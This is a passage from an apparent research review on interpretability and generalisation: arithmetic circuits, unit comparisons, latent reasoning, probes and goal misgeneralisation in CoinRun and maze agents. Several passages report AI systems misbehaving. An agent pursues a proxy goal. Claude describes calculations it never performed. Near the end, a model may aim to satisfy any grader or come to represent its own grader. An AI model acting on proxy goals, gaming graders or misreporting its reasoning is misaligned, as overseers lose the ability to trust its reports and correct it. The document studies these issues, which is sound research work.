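Li, Kaufmann and colleagues repeated their forecast on 79 transformers that turn statements into yes-or-no questions. The network should turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are always the same word in the training data, but they are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

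The networks differed essentially only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. The researchers searched the first three layers for heads that, in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences, gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention just before the question began. Such heads occurred in 59 networks, and 76 per cent of those networks went on to follow the main-clause rule. These made up 85 per cent of all the networks that followed it.

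These figures imply that 53 of the 79 networks followed the main-clause rule: 45 of the 59 with such a head and 8 of the 20 without. The forecast was therefore right for 57 networks, or 72 per cent. Forecasting the main-clause rule for every network would have been right for 67 per cent, so the heads add only a little information.

The researchers' interpretation of these heads also has a problem. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to it could equally be picking out the first auxiliary, which would suggest the opposite forecast. As with the neuron that could stand for "doctor" or "male", we can't tell from familiar sentences which reading is right, and the researchers can prefer one only because they know how the 79 networks turned out. The bracket heads are better evidence in this respect, because familiar strings do contain violations.

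Flattening these heads changed the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and their accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. In this case the heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule they predicted.

### Two ways to follow a shuffle

In the bracket study, a network could score perfectly in training without using the running total. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a task that requires tracking a state. The network reads up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and must give the arrangement after each one. The researchers found that networks learned one of two algorithms, and sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which.

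In the associative algorithm, the network combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. This works because the result does not depend on how the shuffles are grouped. Each step doubles the number of shuffles in a group, so seven steps are enough to combine 100.

The other algorithm starts with parity. Any shuffle can be made by swapping pairs of objects, and the number of swaps for a given shuffle is either always even or always odd. The network computes whether the total is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible arrangements (three of the six, for three objects). It then finds the right one among the rest through a step-by-step combination like the associative algorithm's.

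In networks of the second type, a linear probe can read the parity from early layers, and some heads attend almost entirely to odd shuffles. In associative networks, a linear probe can read the parity only at the last layer or not at all, and no such heads appear. The researchers also copied activations from one run into another to see which parts of the sequence still mattered at each layer. For every network, this test and the probes gave the same classification.

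Both types are usually perfect up to about their training length and then fail abruptly, but associative networks tend to cope with longer sequences. In one experiment, researchers trained five networks on gradually longer sequences. After training on 25 shuffles, all five were perfect at that length. The two that turned out to be associative could already handle 50 shuffles, while the three that used parity could not.

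This result is suggestive, but it comes from only five networks. In later experiments, the researchers sorted networks by how their accuracy fell with length rather than by internal traces, so the result isn't an independent forecast. It also doesn't cleanly separate tracking from curve-fitting, because parity is a true property of the arrangement and the weakness seems to lie in how these networks compute the rest of the answer.

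### Forecasting one answer at a time

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) forecast errors on individual inputs. They worked mainly with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on tasks for which researchers had already found at least part of the mechanism.

In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. It checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, then combines the results. Suppose a new prompt gives the prices in lira instead of dollars, and the item costs 6 with limits of 4 and 9. To forecast whether the model will answer correctly, the researchers take the activations from this prompt that should encode "above the lower limit" and paste them into a familiar prompt in which the item costs $3 and the limits are $5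 and $10. The answer should change from no to yes. If swaps like this produce the answers that the algorithm requires, the researchers predict that the model will answer the new prompt correctly.

On familiar prompts for this task, an ordinary probe at the prompt's last word forecast correctness better than the swaps did, scoring 0.96 to their 0.91 on the scale used in the table of forecasts. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63, and the swaps' score fell only to 0.86. Across ten such changes in five tasks, including new languages, typing errors and rephrased questions, the swaps gave the best forecasts in eight.

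The method needs a known algorithm. On familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where researchers know only a small part of the mechanism, it predicted no better than the model's own confidence did. The changes to the inputs are also mild. Giving a price in lira, for example, alters how a question looks but not what determines the answer.

### Whether a forecast needs causal evidence

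Huang and colleagues conclude that features with a causal role give the most robust forecasts. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a feature can forecast a rule without causing it, and they accept any sign that works, as instrumentalists do. The two groups forecast different things from different evidence.

The bracket study uses only familiar strings to forecast which rule a whole network will follow. A head can be useful for this forecast if it tends to develop in networks that learn the rule, even if it doesn't cause them to follow it. Similarly, people with red hair differ on average in how they respond to some painkillers, but dyeing their hair wouldn't change the response. Flattening a head shows only whether the network needs it, not whether its presence predicts the rule.

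The price study uses activations on the unfamiliar prompt to forecast whether a particular answer will be right, so it can check whether the usual mechanism is still operating on that prompt. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues made their forecasts without activations from the unfamiliar strings, and they found that heads sometimes behave differently on such strings.

Huang and colleagues also show that a causal role isn't enough to make an activation useful for forecasting errors. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but forecast errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. The choice of method also depends on when a researcher needs the forecast. The swaps can be used to monitor a model in use, but not to approve one before seeing any unfamiliar inputs.

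### Many networks or one

To link a particular head to a particular rule, researchers need many comparable networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs they already know. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could train hundreds because their networks were tiny. They expect the approach to be harder to use on larger models, where individual heads matter less.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, applied a similar idea to 48 image classifiers, using pictures of the same seven kinds of object in different styles. They extracted the circuit each classifier uses for each kind of object and compared circuits across styles. They scored each classifier by the average similarity between circuits for the same kind of object, minus the average for different kinds. The ranking of classifiers by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking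 by accuracy on a new style, compared with 0.58 for a standard comparison of activations.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of styles grows, but the proof assumes what is at issue, that more accurate classifiers have higher scores. The evidence for this link comes from classifiers whose accuracy is already known. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best classifier is good enough to use.

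Measurements of a network's internals may not predict its behaviour, even when many networks are compared. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) used probes to read the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 language models. They also tested whether each model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. The probes' accuracy on a model was almost no help in predicting how well the model did on this test. Among 13 areas of grammar, they found a significant link only for words such as "herself" that must agree with an earlier noun. The researchers suspect that this link is spurious, because a probe that ignores grammar could also predict results on some grammatical tests.

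Researchers need a different method for a single large model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour. Agents with these tools predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

Researchers who trace a mechanism in detail can forecast a model's behaviour without comparing it with other models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model keeps a count of the characters in the current line, and attention heads use it to estimate how much room is left. The researchers used this account to find character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual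 illusions. Their forecast covers only this one narrow skill.

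## What has been found inside large language models and scientific models

Most of what a large language model does is harder to check than how it counts characters, because nobody can list the states of the world it writes about. Arithmetic is a good place to start because the right answers are known and only the model's method is uncertain.

### One sum, three accounts

A language model can output 95 after "36 + 59 =" without writing out any working. Researchers have proposed three explanations of how it does this.

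In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, do arithmetic. Attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the middle and later layers raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to get the answers right, and most of these neurons each follow a simple rule. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other rules depend on a number's digits or its remainder after division. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

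For 36 + 59, suppose one neuron supports answers from 80 to 110, another supports answers that end in 5, and a third supports answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both support 85, 95 and 105, but the third supports only 95 of these. The right answer therefore gets the highest score, even though no single neuron adds the numbers.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that a model represents each number by its size and by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The model would then add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, a method called the clock algorithm that other researchers had proposed for small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where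 5 is. On the circle of 100, where each unit is 3.6 degrees, 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95. The circle of 100 would be enough without noise, but the circle of 10 helps to distinguish 95 from 94 because they are 36 degrees apart on it instead of 3.6.

The third account, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the sum and the other works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path estimates about 92. The second uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

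Anthropic's researchers found these paths by training a more readable replacement for parts of the model, a method they describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the model.

Claude's explanation doesn't reveal how it computed the sum. When someone asks how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without them.

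### Where the accounts conflict

All three accounts allow for combining an answer's rough size with its exact digits. *Close enough?* (2026) describes similar evidence from 2024, when researchers found that some layers use slowly repeating waves to estimate an answer's size, while others use quickly repeating waves for modular arithmetic.

The first two accounts also match for many individual neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each important neuron in GPT-J as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real inputs with these fitted waves, the neurons kept about 75 per cent of their performance. A neuron whose input peaks whenever a + b ends in 5 is also a heuristic for answers that end in 5. Both groups studied GPT-J, so they may partly be describing the same neurons in different terms.

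They disagree about whether a single procedure produces the sum. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the model has no coherent algorithm. Their main evidence comes from disabling all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on the problems to which that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and it generally fell less on other problems. But a clock could produce the same pattern. If later neurons read the answer from the circles, disabling those that respond to a final 5 would mainly harm sums that end in 5.

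Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the circles matter by running GPT-J on one sum and pasting in their fitted version of a number from another. At the best layer, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 7.21, while pasting in the number's complete activations raised it by 8.34. Their fit uses nine dimensions to represent the circles and the number's size. A fit using the nine dimensions that capture the most variation raised the score by 6.13. When the researchers assigned the numbers to positions in random order, the fit had no causal effect, so the original fit does not succeed only because it is flexible.

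This is good evidence that the model uses the circles to represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found the sum a + b on such circles at the end of the prompt. This is weaker evidence of a clock than they take it to be, because a model that represents every number on circles will represent 95 that way whether it rotated angles or looked up the digits in a table. The decisive step is the one in which neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn the positions of a and b into the position of a + b. They suspect that the neurons use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but could not isolate that computation.

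Anthropic's trace suggests that Claude, at least, uses a lookup table for that step. Its researchers found the same feature for 6 + 9 active when the model completed a journal citation, where finding the year meant adding the volume number to the founding date. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the change in the sum's last digit from 5 to 8.

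Different models may well use different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch to add. If the answer is split into several tokens, the model has to solve modular subproblems, and circles develop. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circles develop depends on the training procedure.

### Can heuristics add up to an algorithm?

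A bag of heuristics can give exact answers. Different whole numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If one path always estimates the sum to within 4 and the other always gets the last digit right, then choosing the number nearest the estimate with that last digit always gives the correct answer, even though neither path can add on its own.

Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J correctly answers 80.5 per cent of sums of two numbers below 100, and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent. If a model combines a rough path with an exact one, an estimate that is too far off should make the answer wrong by exactly 10. Researchers could test this account by checking whether the models' mistakes follow that pattern.

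Nikankin and colleagues compared problems that Llama3-8B solved with problems it failed. The failed problems had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so a lack of heuristics does not explain the failures. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer than in the solved problems.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the rules depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a small core of neurons that were important in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This fixed more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

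The repair shows that the later layers can produce the answer whatever the format, but it doesn't show that the model could have set those neurons correctly itself. Probes can already read the answer in the layers where the researchers copied activations, so those activations may have contained it. The original mistake could have occurred earlier, perhaps when the model worked out which numbers to add in a word problem.

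### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Comparing quantities with units allows a clearer contrast between a correct rule and a heuristic. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families which of two lengths or weights is larger. The correct answer depends on the sign of

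log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r is a number and s is the size of its unit. With logarithms to base 10, 110 cm and 1.2 m give 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. One heuristic favours the quantity with the larger number, 110, and another favours the one with the larger unit, metres.

The models rarely go wrong when one quantity is much larger than the other. In one test, accuracy was 100 per cent when the quantities differed by a factor of between 10 and 100, but only 75 to 79 per cent when they differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. To explain this, the researchers tried to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer, using a weighted sum of cues. These are the shares of variation (R²) that different cues explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths:

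| Cues | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each quantity's size on a shared scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences in number and unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The crude cues predict far better than the correct rule on close pairs. Across all pairs, the result depends on how the cues enter the prediction. When the researchers passed each cue through an S-shaped curve, so that large differences counted less, the correct rule predicted best overall, though it still did badly on close pairs.

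However, the crude cues can't be the whole explanation. They are identical for 110 cm against 1.2 m and for 130 cm against 1.2 m, but the correct answers are opposite, so a model that used only these cues would get one of the two wrong. Some close pairs are easier because both quantities have the same unit, so the larger number is always right. Overall accuracy on close pairs therefore doesn't show how well a model handles the harder pairs, where the units differ.

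The researchers then intervened on the activations. They trained a method to find one set of directions for the difference in number and another for the difference in unit, and replaced the values along each with values from other questions. For example, if the original question is whether 9 km or 5 m is longer, they might take the difference in number from 110 cm against 1.2 m, which is +1.96, and the difference in unit from 4 m against 7 km, which is −3. These sum to −1.04, so the model should now choose the second quantity. The model gave the expected answer in 89.1 per cent of such tests, where chance is 50 per cent. When the researchers instead looked for the two quantities' sizes on a shared scale, the figure was 80.8 per cent.

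Adding the difference in number to the difference in unit is exactly the correct rule, so the interventions compare two ways of organising a correct calculation. The results favour the one that compares numbers with numbers and units with units. Sasaki and colleagues present this as further support for heuristics, but the evidence for heuristics comes from the predictions for close pairs. The researchers also say that a model might combine heuristics with exact computation.

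Models can also encode the result of a comparison but still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers Than They Can Say* (2026), which Sasaki and colleagues cite, Fengting Yuchi and colleagues found that hidden states encode which of two numbers is larger, even when one is in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation.

A version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning often converts units explicitly. To compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it rewrites the first as 45.97 mm and chooses the second. A finding about how a model answers in one step may not apply when the model can write down intermediate results.

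### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models reason through intermediate steps without writing them down. They feed a hidden state, which researchers call a latent thought, back in as the next input. Earlier studies reported recognisable reasoning in these latent thoughts. Coconut seemed to use them to search several paths through a graph at once before settling on the right one. In another model, CODI, they seemed to hold the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

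Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 small and compared them with controls. One control had the same training schedule as Coconut but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the states Coconut feeds back. It showed the same apparent search through the graph, so the feedback can't be what produces the pattern. When the researchers kept the feedback but disturbed the order of the training stages, the pattern reversed. On arithmetic, the control without feedback also contained readable intermediate results more often than CODI did.

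They then removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, Coconut hardly depends on the latent thoughts that researchers had interpreted as a search. It might still use them when they are present and solve the problem another way when they are missing. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on a different problem and replaced its latent thoughts with those from the original problem. On the graph task, this did nothing to restore the original answer, but restoring the original activations at the prompt did, so Coconut apparently solves the task directly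 from the prompt.

In arithmetic, the thoughts do affect the output. Pasting in all of them restored much of the original output, even though the rest of the input came from another problem. But they don't always help. The model with disturbed training did better without its thoughts, even though pasting them in strongly affected its answers.

Written reasoning can be just as misleading. Anthropic found features for an intermediate step when Claude computed the square root of 0.64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. Their method misses much of the computation, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one.

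### Maps of places and dates

Probes can also recover the locations of places from language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict their coordinates from the models' activations. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model reached an R² of about 0.91. Similar probes recovered the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

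Statistics about words alone can produce a map, because writers tend to mention nearby places together. If closer cities share contexts more often, a table of these similarities can serve as a rough table of distances. A method called multidimensional scaling can turn that table into a map, though it can't determine which way the map should face. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan did this for the 50 largest American cities using newspaper text, and the resulting positions correlated with the cities' real latitudes and longitudes.

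Researchers who find a map in a model should therefore compare it with one made from word statistics. In the Pythia experiment described earlier, most of what the probe found was already in the word embeddings. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard, only what the layers add beyond such a baseline would count as learned.

There is clear evidence that models use some geographical facts. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This shows that Claude uses an intermediate fact about which state the city is in, but not that it uses a map, because a list of cities, states and capitals would be enough to produce these answers.

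Researchers could test whether a model uses a map by shifting a town's encoded longitude and asking several questions that depend on it, such as which of two cities is closer and where the sun rises first. If the model uses one map, all the answers should change consistently. If only one answer changes, the encoded longitude is like one of Ptolemy's epicycles, which affected only one planet.

### Proteins, weather and moving balls

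Researchers can check the predictions of scientific models against measurements, but Anthropic notes that they understand little about how biology models predict protein structures so accurately. Physics can provide a test where the training data do not, because researchers can use it to predict what should happen when someone changes the causes.

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill ran such a test in *Investigating Whether Deep Learning Models for Co-Folding Learn the Physics of Protein-Ligand Interactions* (2025). Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with a smaller molecule that binds to it. The researchers took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place. One version used glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold ATP, and another used phenylalanine, whose bulky side chain should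 block the binding pocket. Four models, including AlphaFold 3, largely still put ATP in its original position.

This is what we would expect if the models recognise the enzyme and recall where ATP goes. *Protein Language Models Learn Evolutionary Statistics of Interacting Sequence Motifs* (Zhidian Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence about how such recall might work in a different model, ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing amino acids. The researchers changed each amino acid in a sequence and recorded how the predictions elsewhere shifted, which showed which positions the model treats as linked. When they hid parts of the sequence, short stretches around two touching positions were the most useful for recovering the contact. They concluded that ESM-2 stores pairs of short patterns that tend to touch, rather than working out how the whole chain folds.

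The two findings are consistent, but they come from models with different designs and tasks. Testing both in one model would give stronger evidence. Researchers could find where a co-folding model encodes the shape of the binding pocket, make the glycine substitution, and see whether that encoding changes. If the encoding changes but the predicted position of ATP doesn't, the model has the relevant information but doesn't use it.

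The results for weather models are more mixed. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024), Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave a model called Pangu-Weather artificial starting conditions, such as added heat in the tropics. The simulated atmosphere responded much as theory predicts, although the model had learned from records of real weather. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), a team led by Y. Qiang Sun and Pedram Hassanzadeh retrained a model called FourCastNet on data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. The retrained model could not forecast the strength of Category 5 storms. But when the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast them there from what it had learned elsewhere. It had therefore learned something about strong storms that did not depend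 on location, but it could not extend what it had learned about weak storms to strong ones.

Video models can fail in a similar way even when the physics is simple. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls that moved steadily, fell or collided. The videos followed the laws of motion almost perfectly for speeds and sizes within the training range, but the errors were far larger outside it, and larger models didn't solve the problem. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example, with colour counting most towards similarity, then size, speed and shape.

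Colour has no effect on how a ball moves in these simulations, so Kang and colleagues could recognise the shortcut without examining the network's internals. An intervention could show where in the network the shortcut operates. If changing only the encoded colour of a ball changes its predicted path, the network is using that encoding to predict motion.

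## What each finding would imply for how goals generalise

When conditions change, a model that only predicts can lose accuracy. An AI agent can also keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal, one that matched the intended goal only in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Evidence that a network tracks mechanisms is much stronger evidence about its skill than about its goal.

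### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. Their agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The game generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

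In training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent with the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate can overstate how well it pursues the coin. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained the same way, on 100,000 levels, that got the randomly placed coin 59.13 per cent of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

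The agent could have learned to move right or to head for the wall, since both goals fit the training levels. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

They also looked at the network's critic, an output that estimates future reward. Training uses these estimates to adjust the actor, the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. A researcher who assumed the critic reflected the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted every time that the agent would stop at the wall.

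Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top-right corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese appeared over quite a large region during training.

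### From representations to goals

We can try to predict failures like these from what a network represents:

1. An agent has a goal, which concerns variables that its network represents.
2. If the network represents only a correlate of what earned the reward, the goal attaches to the correlate.
3. When conditions change, the correlate and the rewarded thing separate, and the agent follows the correlate.

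Langosco and colleagues argue for part of this. They expect agents to learn proxies that correlate with reward in training and are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they are simpler or give more frequent feedback. In one of their games, agents earned points in training for opening chests with keys, and chests outnumbered keys. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, including ones they didn't need. The link to representations is a further inference. If it holds, researchers could predict a bad goal by checking whether the network represents the coin.

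The first premise may be false because a network may have no separable goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, prefers to describe language models in terms of computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence the model's actions. He quotes the example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds near the centre of its view. With enough rules of this kind, the robot might keep a room clean without representing a clean room. This is the "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic applied to action. To predict what the robot would do in a new building, we would need to know which rules the building activates.

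Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, which avoids the problem. They compare two explanations of a path τ. One is that an agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other is that a device is following a fixed policy without a goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is the prior probability of each possible reward. In a small grid world, one policy went to the place where the goal had been in training. The negative logarithm of the path's probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the agent explanation made the path e^(30 − 14.1), or about 8 million, times more probable. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a new place. The method gave it only a 7 per cent probability of being an agent. A high probability means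 that a goal summarises the behaviour well, whether or not the network stores one. Langosco and colleagues also note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

Better evidence against the "bag of rules" view comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find plans in the activations of an agent that had no built-in model of the game, and followed how the plans formed. Intervening on these plans changed what the agent did. The plans appeared in training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation. The agent's method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the target at the same time.

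Reinforcement learning can produce an agent that looks ahead, but the agent's plans for moving boxes don't necessarily reveal its goal. If the marked squares were next to a wall in every training puzzle, an agent aiming for marked squares and one aiming for squares by a wall could form the same plans.

### A network that encodes the cheese and heads for the corner

The second premise concerns networks that represent only the correlate. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that a network can represent both the correlate and the intended target and still go elsewhere. They examined a maze network that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

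The researchers placed the cheese freely in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. In others it went to the corner instead.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and 11 of these channels track the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those 11 channels with the ones from another maze. The network's most probable move changed in 40 per cent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent if it was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

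The network therefore encodes the location of the cheese and uses it. Finding that an agent represents the intended target does not show that the target is its goal. This matters even more for language models, which probably represent most things their developers might want, because people write about those things. We would learn more from finding that a network does not represent the target, since the agent could then reach it only by accident or through something correlated with it. But researchers would have to be sure that their probes hadn't missed the representation, as the first probes of the Sudoku network missed its record of rows, columns and boxes.

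Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. They used three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese and were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when they controlled for path length. However, their prediction uses a weighted sum of distances, so it would also fit a network with a single goal that trades closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner.

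"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" calls the 11 channels goal representations, but "a record of where the cheese is" may describe them better. When researchers edit the channels to encode a different location, the network sometimes doesn't go there, just as it sometimes doesn't go to the real cheese. Something else seems to determine whether it goes to the encoded location. A test of the goal itself would keep that location fixed and change how often the network heads for it.

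The third premise can fail because many changes don't separate the correlate from what was rewarded, and because intended behaviour sometimes generalises well. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data rewarding beneficial traits into a model's reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it improved on dozens of evaluations, including some with domains and grading setups not used in training. This is encouraging, but evaluations have graders too, so a model that aims to satisfy any grader could improve in much the same way. The model was also harder to steer towards harm, and a tendency to satisfy graders explains that result less easily.

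### Four agents in low gravity

An agent can track mechanisms or fit curves, and it can have the intended goal or a proxy. To see how the four combinations differ, suppose we test CoinRun agents after moving the coin to the middle of the level and halving gravity.

A jump with upward speed v lasts 2v/g, where g is the strength of gravity. If gravity is halved, the same jump lasts twice as long and carries the agent twice as far, for example six squares instead of three. A mechanism-tracking agent with a variable for gravity can correct its jumps after the first one, while a curve-fitter keeps jumping from the usual places and overshoots.

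| Agent | Coin moved | Gravity halved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks mechanisms, goal is the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Tracks mechanisms, goal is the right-hand end | Reaches the end, misses the coin | Gets the coin | Reaches the end, misses the coin |
| Fits curves, goal is the coin | Gets the coin if the jumps are familiar | Falls | Falls |
| Fits curves, goal is the right-hand end | Reaches the end, misses the coin | Falls | Falls |

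These outcomes follow from the definitions and are not experimental results. Halving gravity separates the trackers from the curve-fitters but can't separate the two goals, because the coin is still at the end. An agent could pass every test of its causal understanding and still have the wrong goal. If researchers find that an agent keeps an encoded value for gravity up to date and uses it to time its jumps, they should expect it to stay skilled in low gravity, but they would have learned nothing about whether it will stop for the coin.

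Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently capable agents contain a world model, but their theorem is not reassuring on this point either, because it covers agents that can pursue a wide range of goals, good and bad.

When both conditions change, only the agent that tracks mechanisms but has the proxy goal fails competently. Langosco and colleagues consider this the more dangerous kind of failure, because an agent can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. They argue that an agent that loses its skill risks only accidents. Accidents can be serious, for instance if the agent runs a power station, but incompetence is usually easier to notice, and an agent that keeps falling into pits can't carry out a long plan.

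A model that only fits curves can still keep its skill in unfamiliar situations. The Othello network that computes its board with narrow rules performed well when researchers forced it to make random legal moves, because its rules covered the positions that followed. The original CoinRun experiment changed only the position of the coin, so we can't tell from it whether the agent had learned how jumping works or only which jumps suit which obstacles.

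### When the mechanism includes the grader

In CoinRun, a program checks whether the agent has reached the coin and then adds 10 points, so both the coin and the program cause the reward. The game agent never observes this program, but language models learn from text that describes how companies train them. A language model could therefore represent its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, as one more mechanism in the world.

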